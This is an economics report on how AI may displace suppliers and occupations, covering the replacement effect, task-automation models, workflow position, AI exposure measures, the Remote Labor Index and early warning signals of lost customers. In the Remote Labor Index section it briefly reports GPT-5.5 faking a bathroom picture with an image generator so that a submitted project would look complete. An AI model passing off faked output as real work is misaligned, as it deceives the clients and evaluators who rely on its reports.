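An incumbent may avoid adding a cheap AI function because it would reduce sales of its existing products. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a translation agency makes a profit of $1,000,000 a year from human translation. An AI service would bring in $600,000 a year and cost $200,000 to run, but it would take away $500,000 of the agency's existing profit. A newcomer would make a $400,000 profit from the service. Suppose also that if both offered it, they would split the $600,000 and each pay their own running costs.

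| Agency's yearly profit | Agency offers the AI service | Agency does not |
|---|---|---|
| No one else offers it | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A newcomer offers it | $600,000 | $500,000 |

The agency does better to wait until a newcomer moves first. Its old profit is then disappearing anyway, so it does better to follow. The replacement effect can therefore delay an incumbent without stopping it permanently.

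Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) gives a different reason for delay. Well-run companies listen to their best customers, who have no use for a cheap product that does the job badly. Newcomers sell it to less demanding buyers and improve it until the best customers want it too. Machine translation has followed some of this path, but translation agencies did not ignore it, and many built post-editing services, in which people correct the machine's output.

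The replacement effect is strongest for a firm that sells what AI replaces, as TP sells its agents' hours. Zoom never sold note-taking by the hour, so it lost no such sales when it added meeting summaries. A separate supplier may therefore face a greater threat from the owner of a neighbouring product than from the largest company in its own trade.

Some incumbents add the new function even when it costs them sales, as Google did when it moved its AI add-ons into its standard plans and AI-Media did when it replaced its own captioning services with software. The replacement effect, a firm's reluctance to displace its own sales, is weaker when the new product is more profitable than the old one, or when competitors are about to offer it anyway.

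Bundling should beat separate suppliers where the function is cheap to run, many customers want it and the incumbent earns little from the old way of doing the work. Separate suppliers should have more time where adding the function would undercut the incumbent's main product and no rival is forcing the incumbent to add it.

### Same staff, different bundles

Suppose two small companies each employ four editors who add furniture to photographs. One sells to estate agents who list homes on Zillow, and the other sells to furniture makers for their catalogues. The editors do identical work, so they get the same occupation score, and the companies get the same score if it is calculated from payroll. But only the first company has to compete with a built-in version of its service, because Zillow offers one and the software the furniture makers use does not.

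An occupation's exposure score also does not change when a software company adds a function to its product. A task rating can indicate whether a built-in version is technically feasible. But the price a separate supplier can still charge depends on which products its customers already have, how well the built-in version suits them, and how much they would save by dropping the supplier. More accurate task ratings would not provide this information about customers.

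## Why does a supplier's place in the customer's work matter?

When AI makes one step in a piece of work cheaper, much of the saving can go to whoever performs the remaining steps. A supplier's workflow position is the set of steps it performs for the customer, along with any control it has over the customer's data and relationship and any liability it bears for mistakes. Economists have mostly studied this within a single job, where one worker does every step, but some of their reasoning also applies to firms.

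### When one weak step spoils the whole

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the component that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. It defines a worker's skill at a task as the share of the product's full value expected to remain after the worker does it, and multiplies these shares together. Ten tasks done at 0.95 each leave 60% of the value, while nine done at 0.99 and one at 0.5 leave only 46%. The model assumes that every task is essential and that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. It predicts that firms will group workers of similar skill, because a careful worker adds more value when the other workers are careful too.

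Kremer also considered work done in stages, where someone can stop a faulty item before the next stage. The most skilled people then do the last stages, because a mistake there ruins the most completed work. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. Each stage can belong to a separate firm.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, applied the model to machines. A worker divides a fixed number of hours, h, among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. The employer can hand k of the tasks to a machine of quality θ, which frees the worker's time for the others. Imas and Shukla set out the result:

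- output before = (a × h / n)^n
- output after = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has eight hours and four tasks, and productivity is 1, so the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The worker gives each task two hours.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output, machine quality 1 | Output, machine quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 19 | 38 |
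| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | No worker | 1 | 16 |

A machine half as good as the worker still raises output by 19% if it takes over one of the four tasks. A machine as good as the worker quadruples output when it does two or three of them. If it does all four, output falls back to its original level, but the employer no longer pays a wage. One reader of Imas and Shukla's post concluded that workers may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

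The gains depend on quality rising in proportion to the time spent, which is a generous assumption. A third reading of a contract adds little when the translator has already checked it twice. The model also treats every task as essential, though some tasks on an occupation's list are not.

Employers may automate tasks in groups, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, automating the first few tasks in a closely related group barely changes output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step if it already does the neighbouring one, and that jobs whose exposed steps are scattered use AI less. An exposure score that averages over tasks leaves out their order.

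### Which tasks AI takes

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) also assume in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that workers can move time between tasks. In their model, software replaces labour within a task more easily than one task can substitute for another. Employment in an occupation then falls as the average exposure of its tasks increases, and rises as that exposure becomes more concentrated, measured by its variance across tasks.

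Suppose two occupations each have five equally important tasks. In one, every task has an exposure of 0.4. In the other, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and three have none. Both average 0.4, but concentration is 0 in the first and 0.24 in the second, so the model predicts larger job losses in the first. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic switching, which replaced nearly everything telephone operators did, with software that files an economist's expense claims, which takes over one narrow task.

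Hampole and colleagues tested the model by matching AI applications in employees' résumés with O*NET tasks from 2010 to 2023. A rise of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while an equal rise in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses. The data largely predate generative AI, and résumés miss AI that firms buy from outside, so the effects of today's systems may differ in size.

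In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) look at how the difficulty of automated tasks affects pay and employment. They assume that a worker who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, and that each worker must perform all the tasks in an occupation that machines do not. If automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the hard tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers pay and raises employment.

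The main example is two US clerical occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, while stock and inventory clerks kept mostly counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

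The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. The same pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became more productive and employers needed no more of their output. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for an occupation's work is elastic.

The model predicts lower pay and more jobs when machines take over the harder tasks. In translation, post-editing rates fell, but employers did not hire more translators, perhaps because demand did not grow enough.

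### The same step, two firms

Suppose a manufacturer pays a translation agency $100 for each document. As the prime contractor, the agency signs the contract with the manufacturer, pays a subcontractor $70 to produce the translation, then checks it and answers for any mistakes. It keeps $30 before its own costs. The agency and the subcontractor both employ translators, so an exposure score based on payroll would be the same for each.

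AI then cuts the price of production to $10. Rival agencies can buy production at the same price, so competition brings the client's price down to $60. The subcontractor's revenue falls from $70 to $10 a document, so it would need seven times as many documents to earn as much as before. The prime contractor's margin rises from $30 to $50. Of the $60 saved on production, the client gets $40 and the prime contractor gets $20.

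The prime contractor gains only while the price stays above $40. Competition pushes the price down further when more firms can do the checking and win the client's trust, and a production score does not measure how many firms can.

Freelancers in the subcontractor's position could try to sell more of the steps. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related job posts asked for slightly more tasks than other posts, and combined tasks that clients had requested together less often. The AI-related posts also had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. These are posted budgets, though, and projects that involve AI may simply be bigger. Both companies also benefit from an optimistic account of AI and freelancing.

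### When the client takes the work in-house

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give a simple rule for when a client should stop buying a service. Doing the work itself has a fixed yearly cost, for the people and knowledge needed to oversee it, plus a cost per job. It pays once the number of jobs a year exceeds

fixed yearly cost / (outside price − in-house cost per job)

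Suppose overseeing translation in-house would cost the manufacturer a fixed $70,000 a year. Before AI, each document would cost $85 in-house, including $15 for specifying and checking it, against $100 from a supplier. The manufacturer would therefore need about 4,700 documents a year to cover the cost of oversight. After AI, a document costs $25 in-house, including the same $15, against $60 from a supplier, and the break-even volume drops to 2,000. A manufacturer with 3,000 documents a year would have bought translations before AI and would now do the work itself.

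| Per document, 3,000 a year | Before AI | After AI, bought at $60 | After AI, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's cost | $100 | $60 | $48 |
| Prime contractor keeps | $30 | $50 | $0 |
| Subcontractor receives | $70 | $10 | $0 |

The prime contractor can prevent this by cutting its price to just under $48, which still leaves it about $38. The $38 is what the client would spend on specifying, overseeing and checking each document. Cheaper production does not change this amount, because it benefits both the client and the contractor. As long as AI lowers only the cost of production, any client that bought at $100 before would still pay enough to leave the contractor $30 or more, but the subcontractor has no such protection.

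American legal services offer a partial test. The largest law firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 with almost no increase in billable hours. Zhang, Esposito and Yang attribute this to clients moving their price-sensitive work to cheaper firms, which leaves the largest firms with clients and cases for which they can charge more. Clients do not seem to have built up their own legal departments, since the share of privately employed lawyers working outside law firms and other legal-services companies rose only from 28.7% in 2019 to 29.0% in 2024. But in-house lawyers may be handling more work without added staff, which headcount would not show.

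Individuals have changed more. In fiscal 2025, 16.8% of federal civil cases other than prison petitions involved someone without a lawyer, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. Some of these people would otherwise not have sued, so lawyers did not lose a client in every such case.

There is little evidence that AI caused the law firms' gains. Much of the movement of work between firms began before generative AI. Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who work for a company that sells AI benchmarks, found that decline was no faster in the specialties where AI agents perform best. They suggest that agents are still too unreliable to make complex work cheap to do in-house. In an October 2026 test, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the legal tasks.

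Other arguments favor buying more from outside. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that a specialist can spread the cost of following new rules and models over hundreds of clients, while a firm doing the work itself bears the full cost. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), building software in-house is now cheaper to start but creates a new dependence on AI suppliers. Taking work in-house may still be worthwhile, but both factors raise the number of jobs a client needs to justify it.

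### Can the output be specified and checked?

Levanon, whose tests found little link between exposure scores and job losses, argues instead that a job is at risk when it is codifiable, meaning that its output can be specified, produced and verified without much human judgement, accountability or management of relationships. Little of a records clerk's job is left once the automatable tasks are removed, whereas a manager still has to make decisions, persuade people and answer for the result. He adds that task lists omit accountability because it belongs to a position rather than a task.

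His account differs from the older division between routine and non-routine work because it includes skilled jobs. Translation, his main example, takes years to learn, but software can increasingly produce the output, and translators' employment has fallen.

The evidence on translation only partly supports this. Product descriptions and web pages fit well, since readers tolerate small errors. But a client who cannot read Japanese cannot check a Japanese contract, and many clients in law and medicine still pay a person to check their translations. Producing translations has become easier more quickly than checking them has, which is one reason for post-editing, where a person corrects machine output.

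A harder problem is that he judged which jobs were codifiable after seeing which had shrunk. Secretaries are an awkward case because their employment, relative to the average job, fell 2.5% a year in 2015–19 but grew 0.9% a year in 2023–25. He conjectures that earlier software had already removed their codifiable tasks, but concedes that he reached this explanation afterwards. For human resources specialists, growth slowed from 6.6% to 1.6% a year but stayed positive, and he admits that a slowdown after a boom can have many causes.

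A rating made in advance would be more convincing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* has a rubric that could serve this purpose. It rates tasks by how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks, and how much context they require. A task that scores high on at least three of these counts as complex. A short product text would presumably be simple and a merger contract complex, although both belong to the same occupation.

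Levanon expects claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists to start declining within two to three years. Hampole and colleagues' model instead predicts rising demand for compensation and benefits specialists, because their exposure is low on average and concentrated in a few tasks, which leaves them other work to move to. The two forecasts concern different generations of AI, so a decline among these specialists would not refute the model outright, but it would support Levanon's view that the remaining tasks must also be hard to codify.

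### What protects a position

Liability protects a supplier when the customer needs someone to take responsibility for the result, as courts do with certified transcripts. In Zhang, Esposito and Yang's model, a client allows AI on a piece of work if the benefit exceeds the perceived risk multiplied by the value at stake. If AI saves $500 and the client sees a 1% chance of losing the full value at stake, it will allow AI on matters worth up to $50,000. If the perceived chance falls to 0.1%, the limit rises to $500,000. Clients would therefore gradually allow AI on more valuable work as agents improve, and could do so sooner if an AI company agreed to cover losses. Where the law requires a licensed person, reliability alone would not be enough.

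A supplier has an advantage when it holds records the customer cannot easily move or rebuild, such as years of approved translations or patient histories. This advantage weakens once the customer's own AI agent can log in and read them, or once a regulator requires the supplier to let customers take their data elsewhere. It lasts longer if the useful data come from many customers, because no single customer could reproduce them.

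In the translation example, the manufacturer's checking and oversight costs protected the prime contractor. If better agents cut the checking cost from $15 to $5 a document and the yearly oversight cost from $70,000 to $20,000, doing the work in-house would cost the manufacturer about $22 a document. The contractor could then keep at most about $12 a document, far less than its original $30. So although the contractor gained when AI could only draft, it would lose if AI could also check.

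A relationship with the customer seems to matter most where quality is hard to judge and mistakes are expensive, as with the largest law firms. Elsewhere it can offer little protection against displacement. Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, about 1.6 million people in the United States, depend on relationships with buyers, yet their numbers have been falling relative to the average job. Levanon attributes this to purchasing departments moving their orders to online portals and marketplaces. An AI agent that compares suppliers and places orders for the buyer would take this change further.

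## Do measures of actual AI use or firm-level scores predict better?

Measures based on what people use AI for agree slightly better with official job projections than the Eloundou scores do. Tests against actual unemployment and hiring have so far found a much weaker relationship. Some newer measures rate finished projects, start-ups or whole companies instead of occupations, so they come closer to measuring which businesses lose customers.

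### Counting the work people give to AI

In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure (Massenkoff and McCrory 2026, *Labor market impacts of AI*). The measure counts a task only if the 2023 Eloundou ratings class it as feasible for a language model and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

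Suppose an office clerk spends 40% of the week entering data, 30% writing letters, 20% checking invoices and 10% moving boxes. Companies have automated the data entry with Claude, people write such letters with Claude's help, and hardly anyone uses it to check invoices. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55%. If a chatbot could halve the time for every task except moving boxes, the clerk's beta, weighted by the same time shares, would be 90%.

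The gap between potential and actual use is often wider in real occupations. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of the work, but Claude's observed use covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, then data entry keyers at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero because their tasks hardly appear in the data.

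Massenkoff and McCrory compared the scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The Eloundou score alone showed no link. But the improvement is small. Programmers, with 75% observed exposure, would have projected growth only 4.5 points lower over the whole decade than an occupation with no exposure. Levanon estimates that customer service representatives have recently been losing nearly that much every year relative to the average job.

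The agreement between observed exposure and the bureau's projections also doesn't show that observed exposure predicts actual outcomes. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past government projections got the direction of change right but added little to a simple continuation of earlier trends. According to TechInformed, the bureau's newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, assume that computers will handle more customer service interactions. If the older projections made similar assumptions, they agree with observed exposure partly because both rely on the same guess about AI.

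Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear effect of exposure on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The method can detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have shown a recession that doubled exposed workers' unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it could easily miss a slow decline.

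Hiring gives a slightly stronger signal. Since ChatGPT's release, workers aged 22 to 25 have started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and there is no such fall among workers over 25. It agrees with the payroll evidence on young workers, but the same objection about interest rates applies.

Observed exposure also covers only Anthropic's users. Claude is especially popular for coding, which helps put programmers at the top of the list. Anthropic's data does not include web pages read through Google Translate or transcripts made in Google Meet.

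A more basic problem with usage records is that they don't show whether the people using AI belong to the occupation in question, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out. If a translator uses Claude to translate a contract, and an importer who used to pay a translator does the same, both count as translation. But the translator may be working faster, while the importer has stopped paying for translation. Giving more weight to automated use helps distinguish them only if the importer is more likely than the translator to accept a draft without revising it, which seems plausible but is hard to check.

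Microsoft's applicability score, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, matches conversations with its Copilot assistant to work activities, which are broader than tasks. It also accounts for how often Copilot succeeded and whether it did at least a moderate share of the activity. This makes it better than the other usage measure at capturing the quality of AI's work, since frequent use does not prove good results. The evidence linking the score to jobs is weak, because Broady and colleagues' comparison mostly covers years before generative AI was common at work.

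### Four categories from five sources

The exposure categories that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026 combine both usage measures with three ratings of what AI could do. The ratings are the Felten score, the Eloundou score, and a score by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang that uses the Eloundou rubric but has an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, do the rating.

The bureau first converted each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then took the median of the three feasibility ranks and, separately, of the two usage ranks. An occupation with feasibility ranks of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40 gets 0.75, so one unusual rating has little effect. The median of two usage ranks is their average, so ranks of 0.80 and 0.50 give 0.65, and an error in either score changes the result. A clustering algorithm then sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and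 very high exposure. The bureau estimated at least one missing rank for 75 of the 831 occupations.

The top category holds 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total. It includes customer service representatives and web developers, whose prospects differ. The bureau offers the categories to help with career planning, not as forecasts, and says they do not distinguish automation from assistance.

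The categories are a particularly poor guide for illustrators and people who edit photographs, because most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. The feasibility ratings also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, and averaging them reduces the disagreement between them but doesn't bring them up to date.

A steep projected decline also does not show that AI is the cause. TechInformed reports that the bureau expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% by 2035, mainly because of automated phone systems.

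### Adding human necessity and demand

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, April 2026) accounts for two factors that exposure scores leave out: whether the work needs a person and whether lower prices would raise sales. It sorts more than 900 occupations into four groups. Highly exposed jobs are at high risk of automation if they do not need a person and lower prices would not raise sales much. Those that need a person but have weak demand will probably reorganise, perhaps with fewer staff. Exposed jobs with strong enough demand may grow.

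Richmond counts three reasons why work might need a person: a licence or legal responsibility, a relationship such as teaching, or physical presence. Court reporters score among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions still require a person to certify the transcript. Accounting for that requirement matches what has happened to court reporting better than the Eloundou score alone. The measure leaves out a mere preference for dealing with people, so customer service representatives count as unprotected even though many callers prefer a human.

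The demand estimates are the weakest part. Richmond had an OpenAI model estimate how much more of each occupation's output buyers would want if the price fell by 10%. Demand for firefighters came out among the least responsive and demand for graphic designers among the most. Richmond calls these figures rough proxies. Translation rates have also fallen by much more than 10%, and demand may respond differently when a price halves.

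Demand for an occupation's output can also differ from demand for the people who now produce it. Buyers who can make designs themselves may want many more of them and still hire fewer graphic designers. Levanon's figures on graphic designers suggest this is already happening.

Richmond checked the groups against work-related use of ChatGPT's consumer version and against unemployment. In the table, the feasible and observed shares are percentages of working time, and the fifth column is the observed share divided by the feasible share.

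| Group | Share of jobs | Feasible for AI | Observed in ChatGPT | Observed ÷ feasible | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

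Richmond treats the heavy use of ChatGPT in high-risk jobs as support for the framework. But people use ChatGPT for a fairly similar share of the feasible work in all four groups, and the share is highest in jobs expected to grow. So most of the difference in use reflects how much of the work is feasible for ChatGPT, which the Eloundou score already measured.

So far, unemployment has risen most among workers in the group where Richmond expected the least change, which does not support the framework. This does not refute it either, because two years is a short time and some jobs in that group are sensitive to the business cycle. Richmond also says the groups are not forecasts of job losses.

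### Scores that change as models improve

The 2023 scores are fixed, while AI keeps improving. Dominski and Lee tried to account for this by rating occupations at five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to agents. According to Lund and colleagues, theirs is the only one of these successors with a clear negative link to employment across all ages, and it also predicted shorter hours and less full-time work.

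The size of the effect is hard to believe. If the fall of 5.6 to 8.5 points per 10 points of exposure is linear, an occupation 30 points more exposed than another would have lost 17 to 26 points relative to it in about two years. Payroll records show no gap that large across all ages, since employment in their most exposed fifth of occupations still grew. The direction may be right, but the estimate probably partly reflects noise or other differences between occupations.

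The Remote Labor Index replaces ratings with tests on real projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, had AI agents attempt complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, and the median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. Human experts compare each result with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

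| Agent | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the last three results. Part of the rise comes from larger budgets and from a second agent that criticised the newer models' work before they submitted it. The budget limit per project was $30 in the original test and $50 for the newer models, except Fable 5, which had $150. The median human price was $200, so some of the successful projects under the $150 limit may have saved little money.

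Progress has been fast, but the models still fail most projects. Newer models have since taken the lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The difference in pass rates is a reason for caution about any exposure score that relies on an AI model's opinion of what AI can do.

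The index's pass mark could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate displacement. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects of this kind are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and handle changes. But a client may accept a worse result if it costs almost nothing. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for image work had fallen by July 2023, more than two years before the best agent in the index scored 2.5%. Some clients presumably accepted AI images that would have failed the test, or used AI for smaller jobs than those in the index.

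Early successes were concentrated in audio, logos, advertisements and report writing, which fits the losses that illustrators and designers report in simple commercial work. The index leaves out customer service and other work that requires direct contact with clients.

### Measures of companies

Eisfeldt and colleagues built their score to study how generative AI affects the value of firms. Share returns are an attractive test because they should reflect both a company's savings from AI and the revenue it loses to AI, whereas a payroll score reflects only the savings. Suppose two companies have the same payroll score because half of each company's payroll pays for exposed work, and each saves $1 million a year on wages. One makes machine tools and keeps its prices the same, so its profit rises by $1 million. The other sells translations, and its customers bargain its prices down by $3 million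 in total, so its profit falls by $2 million.

Share returns are also imperfect evidence of displacement because they measure investors' expectations, which can be wrong. TP's shares, for example, lost more than half their value while its customer care revenue kept growing. Most suppliers in the five trades, including freelancers, home stagers and private companies such as Otter and Rev, have no listed shares.

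*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) pairs the Eisfeldt score with a sign of actual adoption, whether a company's job ads ask for generative AI skills or mention generative AI tools. The data cover nearly all online job postings in the United States up to October 2024. But a company can easily adopt AI without advertising for it, and a one-person business posts no jobs. A business's own adoption is also a weak indicator of whether it will be displaced, because that depends on what its customers adopt.

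Another approach scores occupations by what AI companies are trying to sell. Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the money*, took AI start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator and had a language model judge whether each product matched each occupation's description. An occupation's score depends on how many start-ups match it. Investors have screened these companies for commercial promise, so the index includes some judgement about costs and demand that the older scores lack. Judges and surgeons score lower than on ability-based measures, probably because mistakes in their work are serious.

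General office clerks have the highest score, but Levanon found that their employment has barely changed. The index might still prove right later, since it describes products that companies are only now building. Fenoaltea and colleagues make no claim about jobs and do not present the index as a forecast.

The start-up index has two weaknesses as a measure of suppliers' exposure. It counts a start-up that sells drafting software to translation agencies the same as one that sells finished translations to the agencies' customers, although only the second competes with the agencies. It also leaves out features that established companies build themselves, such as Google's meeting transcripts and Chrome's free translation.

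A company that pays for an AI tool probably uses it, but spending totals miss much AI use because the tools are bundled with other products. A company that uses the AI features in Google's standard business plans, for example, has no separate AI bill. Spending totals also mix agencies that buy AI to serve their customers with customers who buy it to replace an agency. To separate the two, a study would have to follow the same customer's payments to both the AI company and the old supplier.

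OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, comes closer to measuring business displacement by comparing what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. It reports that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows. A lost order on Upwork is lost revenue for the freelancer's business, although work elsewhere may replace it.

For suppliers of finished work such as logos and animations, the Remote Labor Index is the most useful published measure, because it rates the thing the customer buys and records what the customer paid. However, it doesn't measure how much quality a customer will give up for a lower price. Observed exposure is more useful for identifying occupations where hiring may slow, but it can point to the wrong part of a company. At TP, for example, customer care is still growing and the losses came from content moderation,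 even though customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure.

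## Which early signs show that a line of business is losing its customers?

Nobody has yet shown that a public measure can predict when a business is about to lose customers to AI. Two studies come close to showing this, one using company filings and the other share prices. For small suppliers, freelance job posts seem to be the fastest indicator.

A useful early sign appears before revenue falls, while the supplier still has time to respond. It tracks a single line of business, such as human captioning, rather than an occupation or a whole company, because company-wide figures can hide a decline. At AI-Media, for example, growth in software subscriptions partly hid the collapse of the older captioning services. The sign must also be testable against past cases, including those where it gave a false alarm.

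### Eight possible signals

| Signal | Public source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | Freelance marketplaces, Nimdzi's surveys of agencies | Suppliers can lose orders while prices hold |
| New freelance job posts | Upwork and similar sites | Mostly short, remote projects |
| An established product adds the function at no extra charge | Company announcements and price lists | Separate suppliers can keep growing, as Otter did |
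| Share of work that customers do themselves | Employment surveys by industry | Misses work that AI does without extra staff |
| Contracts change from hours to results | Annual reports, such as TP's | Most contracts are private |
| Volume rises while revenue falls | Companies that publish both | Few do, and revenue has already fallen |
| Warnings in company filings | Annual reports | Many companies print similar warnings |
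| Share prices | Stock exchanges | Investors may be wrong, and most small suppliers are unlisted |

Price per unit can be a misleading sign. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes research on Google Translate in which freelance translators' earnings fell without a significant change in their prices, so tracking prices would have missed the decline. On the Chinese art platform described earlier, anime prices fell by 64% but revenue rose.

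Comparing volume with revenue is most useful before total revenue drops, because falling prices can be a warning even while revenue is growing. Suppose a captioning firm sells 1,000 hours at $100 and a year later sells 1,300 hours at $80. Revenue has grown from $100,000 to $104,000, but only because volume rose 30% while the price fell 20%. If the price falls another 20% the next year and volume grows by just 10%, revenue drops to about $91,500.

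Freelance job posts react quickly. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research showing that, within substitutable work, short-term jobs fell most. A drop in posts may therefore reveal little about agencies with yearly contracts.

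*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* compares ChatGPT use with Upwork posts in 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, the pattern fits substitution, meaning that the category's share of Upwork posts fell where people used ChatGPT heavily for the work, or rose where they used it less. But the ChatGPT data come from the second half of 2025, the end of the period studied, so the comparison describes a shift that had already happened.

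More recent figures in the same report are mixed for the five trades. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, data entry and transcription fell from about 1.39% of Upwork posts to 1.09%, and art and illustration fell from 1.24% to 1.10%. Customer service and technical support rose from 1.12% to 1.23%, although US employment of customer service representatives had been shrinking. A category's share of posts can rise while its number of posts falls.

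### Company filings

Filings can help predict losses when researchers use them to find out what a company does. In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used language models to summarise the technology described in US listed companies' annual reports. They then compared the summaries with other firms' recent patents, giving more weight to valuable patents. A company is highly exposed if those patents closely resemble the technology it sells or uses.

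From 1997 to 2019, a company one standard deviation more exposed than another had profit growth about 11% lower over one year and 29% lower over five. Its revenue, market share and employment also tended to do worse. This measure is the closest thing to a tested indicator of business displacement, though it predates generative AI and covers whole companies rather than individual lines of business.

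The measure would also miss much of what happened in the five trades, because it leaves out unlisted firms and unpatented innovations. A free feature in another company's product, for example, may never appear in a patent. The language models had also learned from text written after most of these filings, so their summaries may contain some hindsight.

Companies' own warnings are a less promising sign. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) finds that many US firms tell investors they might lose market share to AI rivals or adopt AI too slowly. These warnings are too common to identify the few firms in trouble. A change in wording might help identify them, for example if a company describes a general risk one year and lower prices on a named service the next.

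*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) sorts passages from annual reports by type of AI risk, which would make it easier to track changes in the risks companies report. However, it puts displacement, failure to adapt and shrinking margins in one category, so a company whose customers are leaving would get the same label as one that fears falling behind.

### Share prices

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tested a share-price signal against exposure scores. They estimated how each company's shares moved in weeks when the use of AI agents grew faster, after allowing for overall market movements. Their data on AI use came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. They then followed the job ads of 1,784 listed US companies.

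A company whose shares moved one standard deviation more strongly with agent use had 2.1% lower growth in job ads over the next six months, and 3.2% lower over nine. Borri and colleagues also gave each company three exposure scores, averaged over its job ads: Eloundou's, an older one by Michael Webb, and Anthropic's observed exposure. Once they adjusted for industry and company characteristics, none of the three predicted job ads at the 5% significance level, but the share-price measure still did at six and nine months.

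The market signal did better on hiring, but it may give high ratings to companies that are not losing customers. A company rates high if its shares tend to rise when agent use speeds up, so investors probably expected it to gain. High-rated companies also went on to mention AI agents more often in their filings, and may simply have needed fewer new staff. A supplier losing customers to AI should see its shares fall when agent use speeds up, which would give it a low rating.

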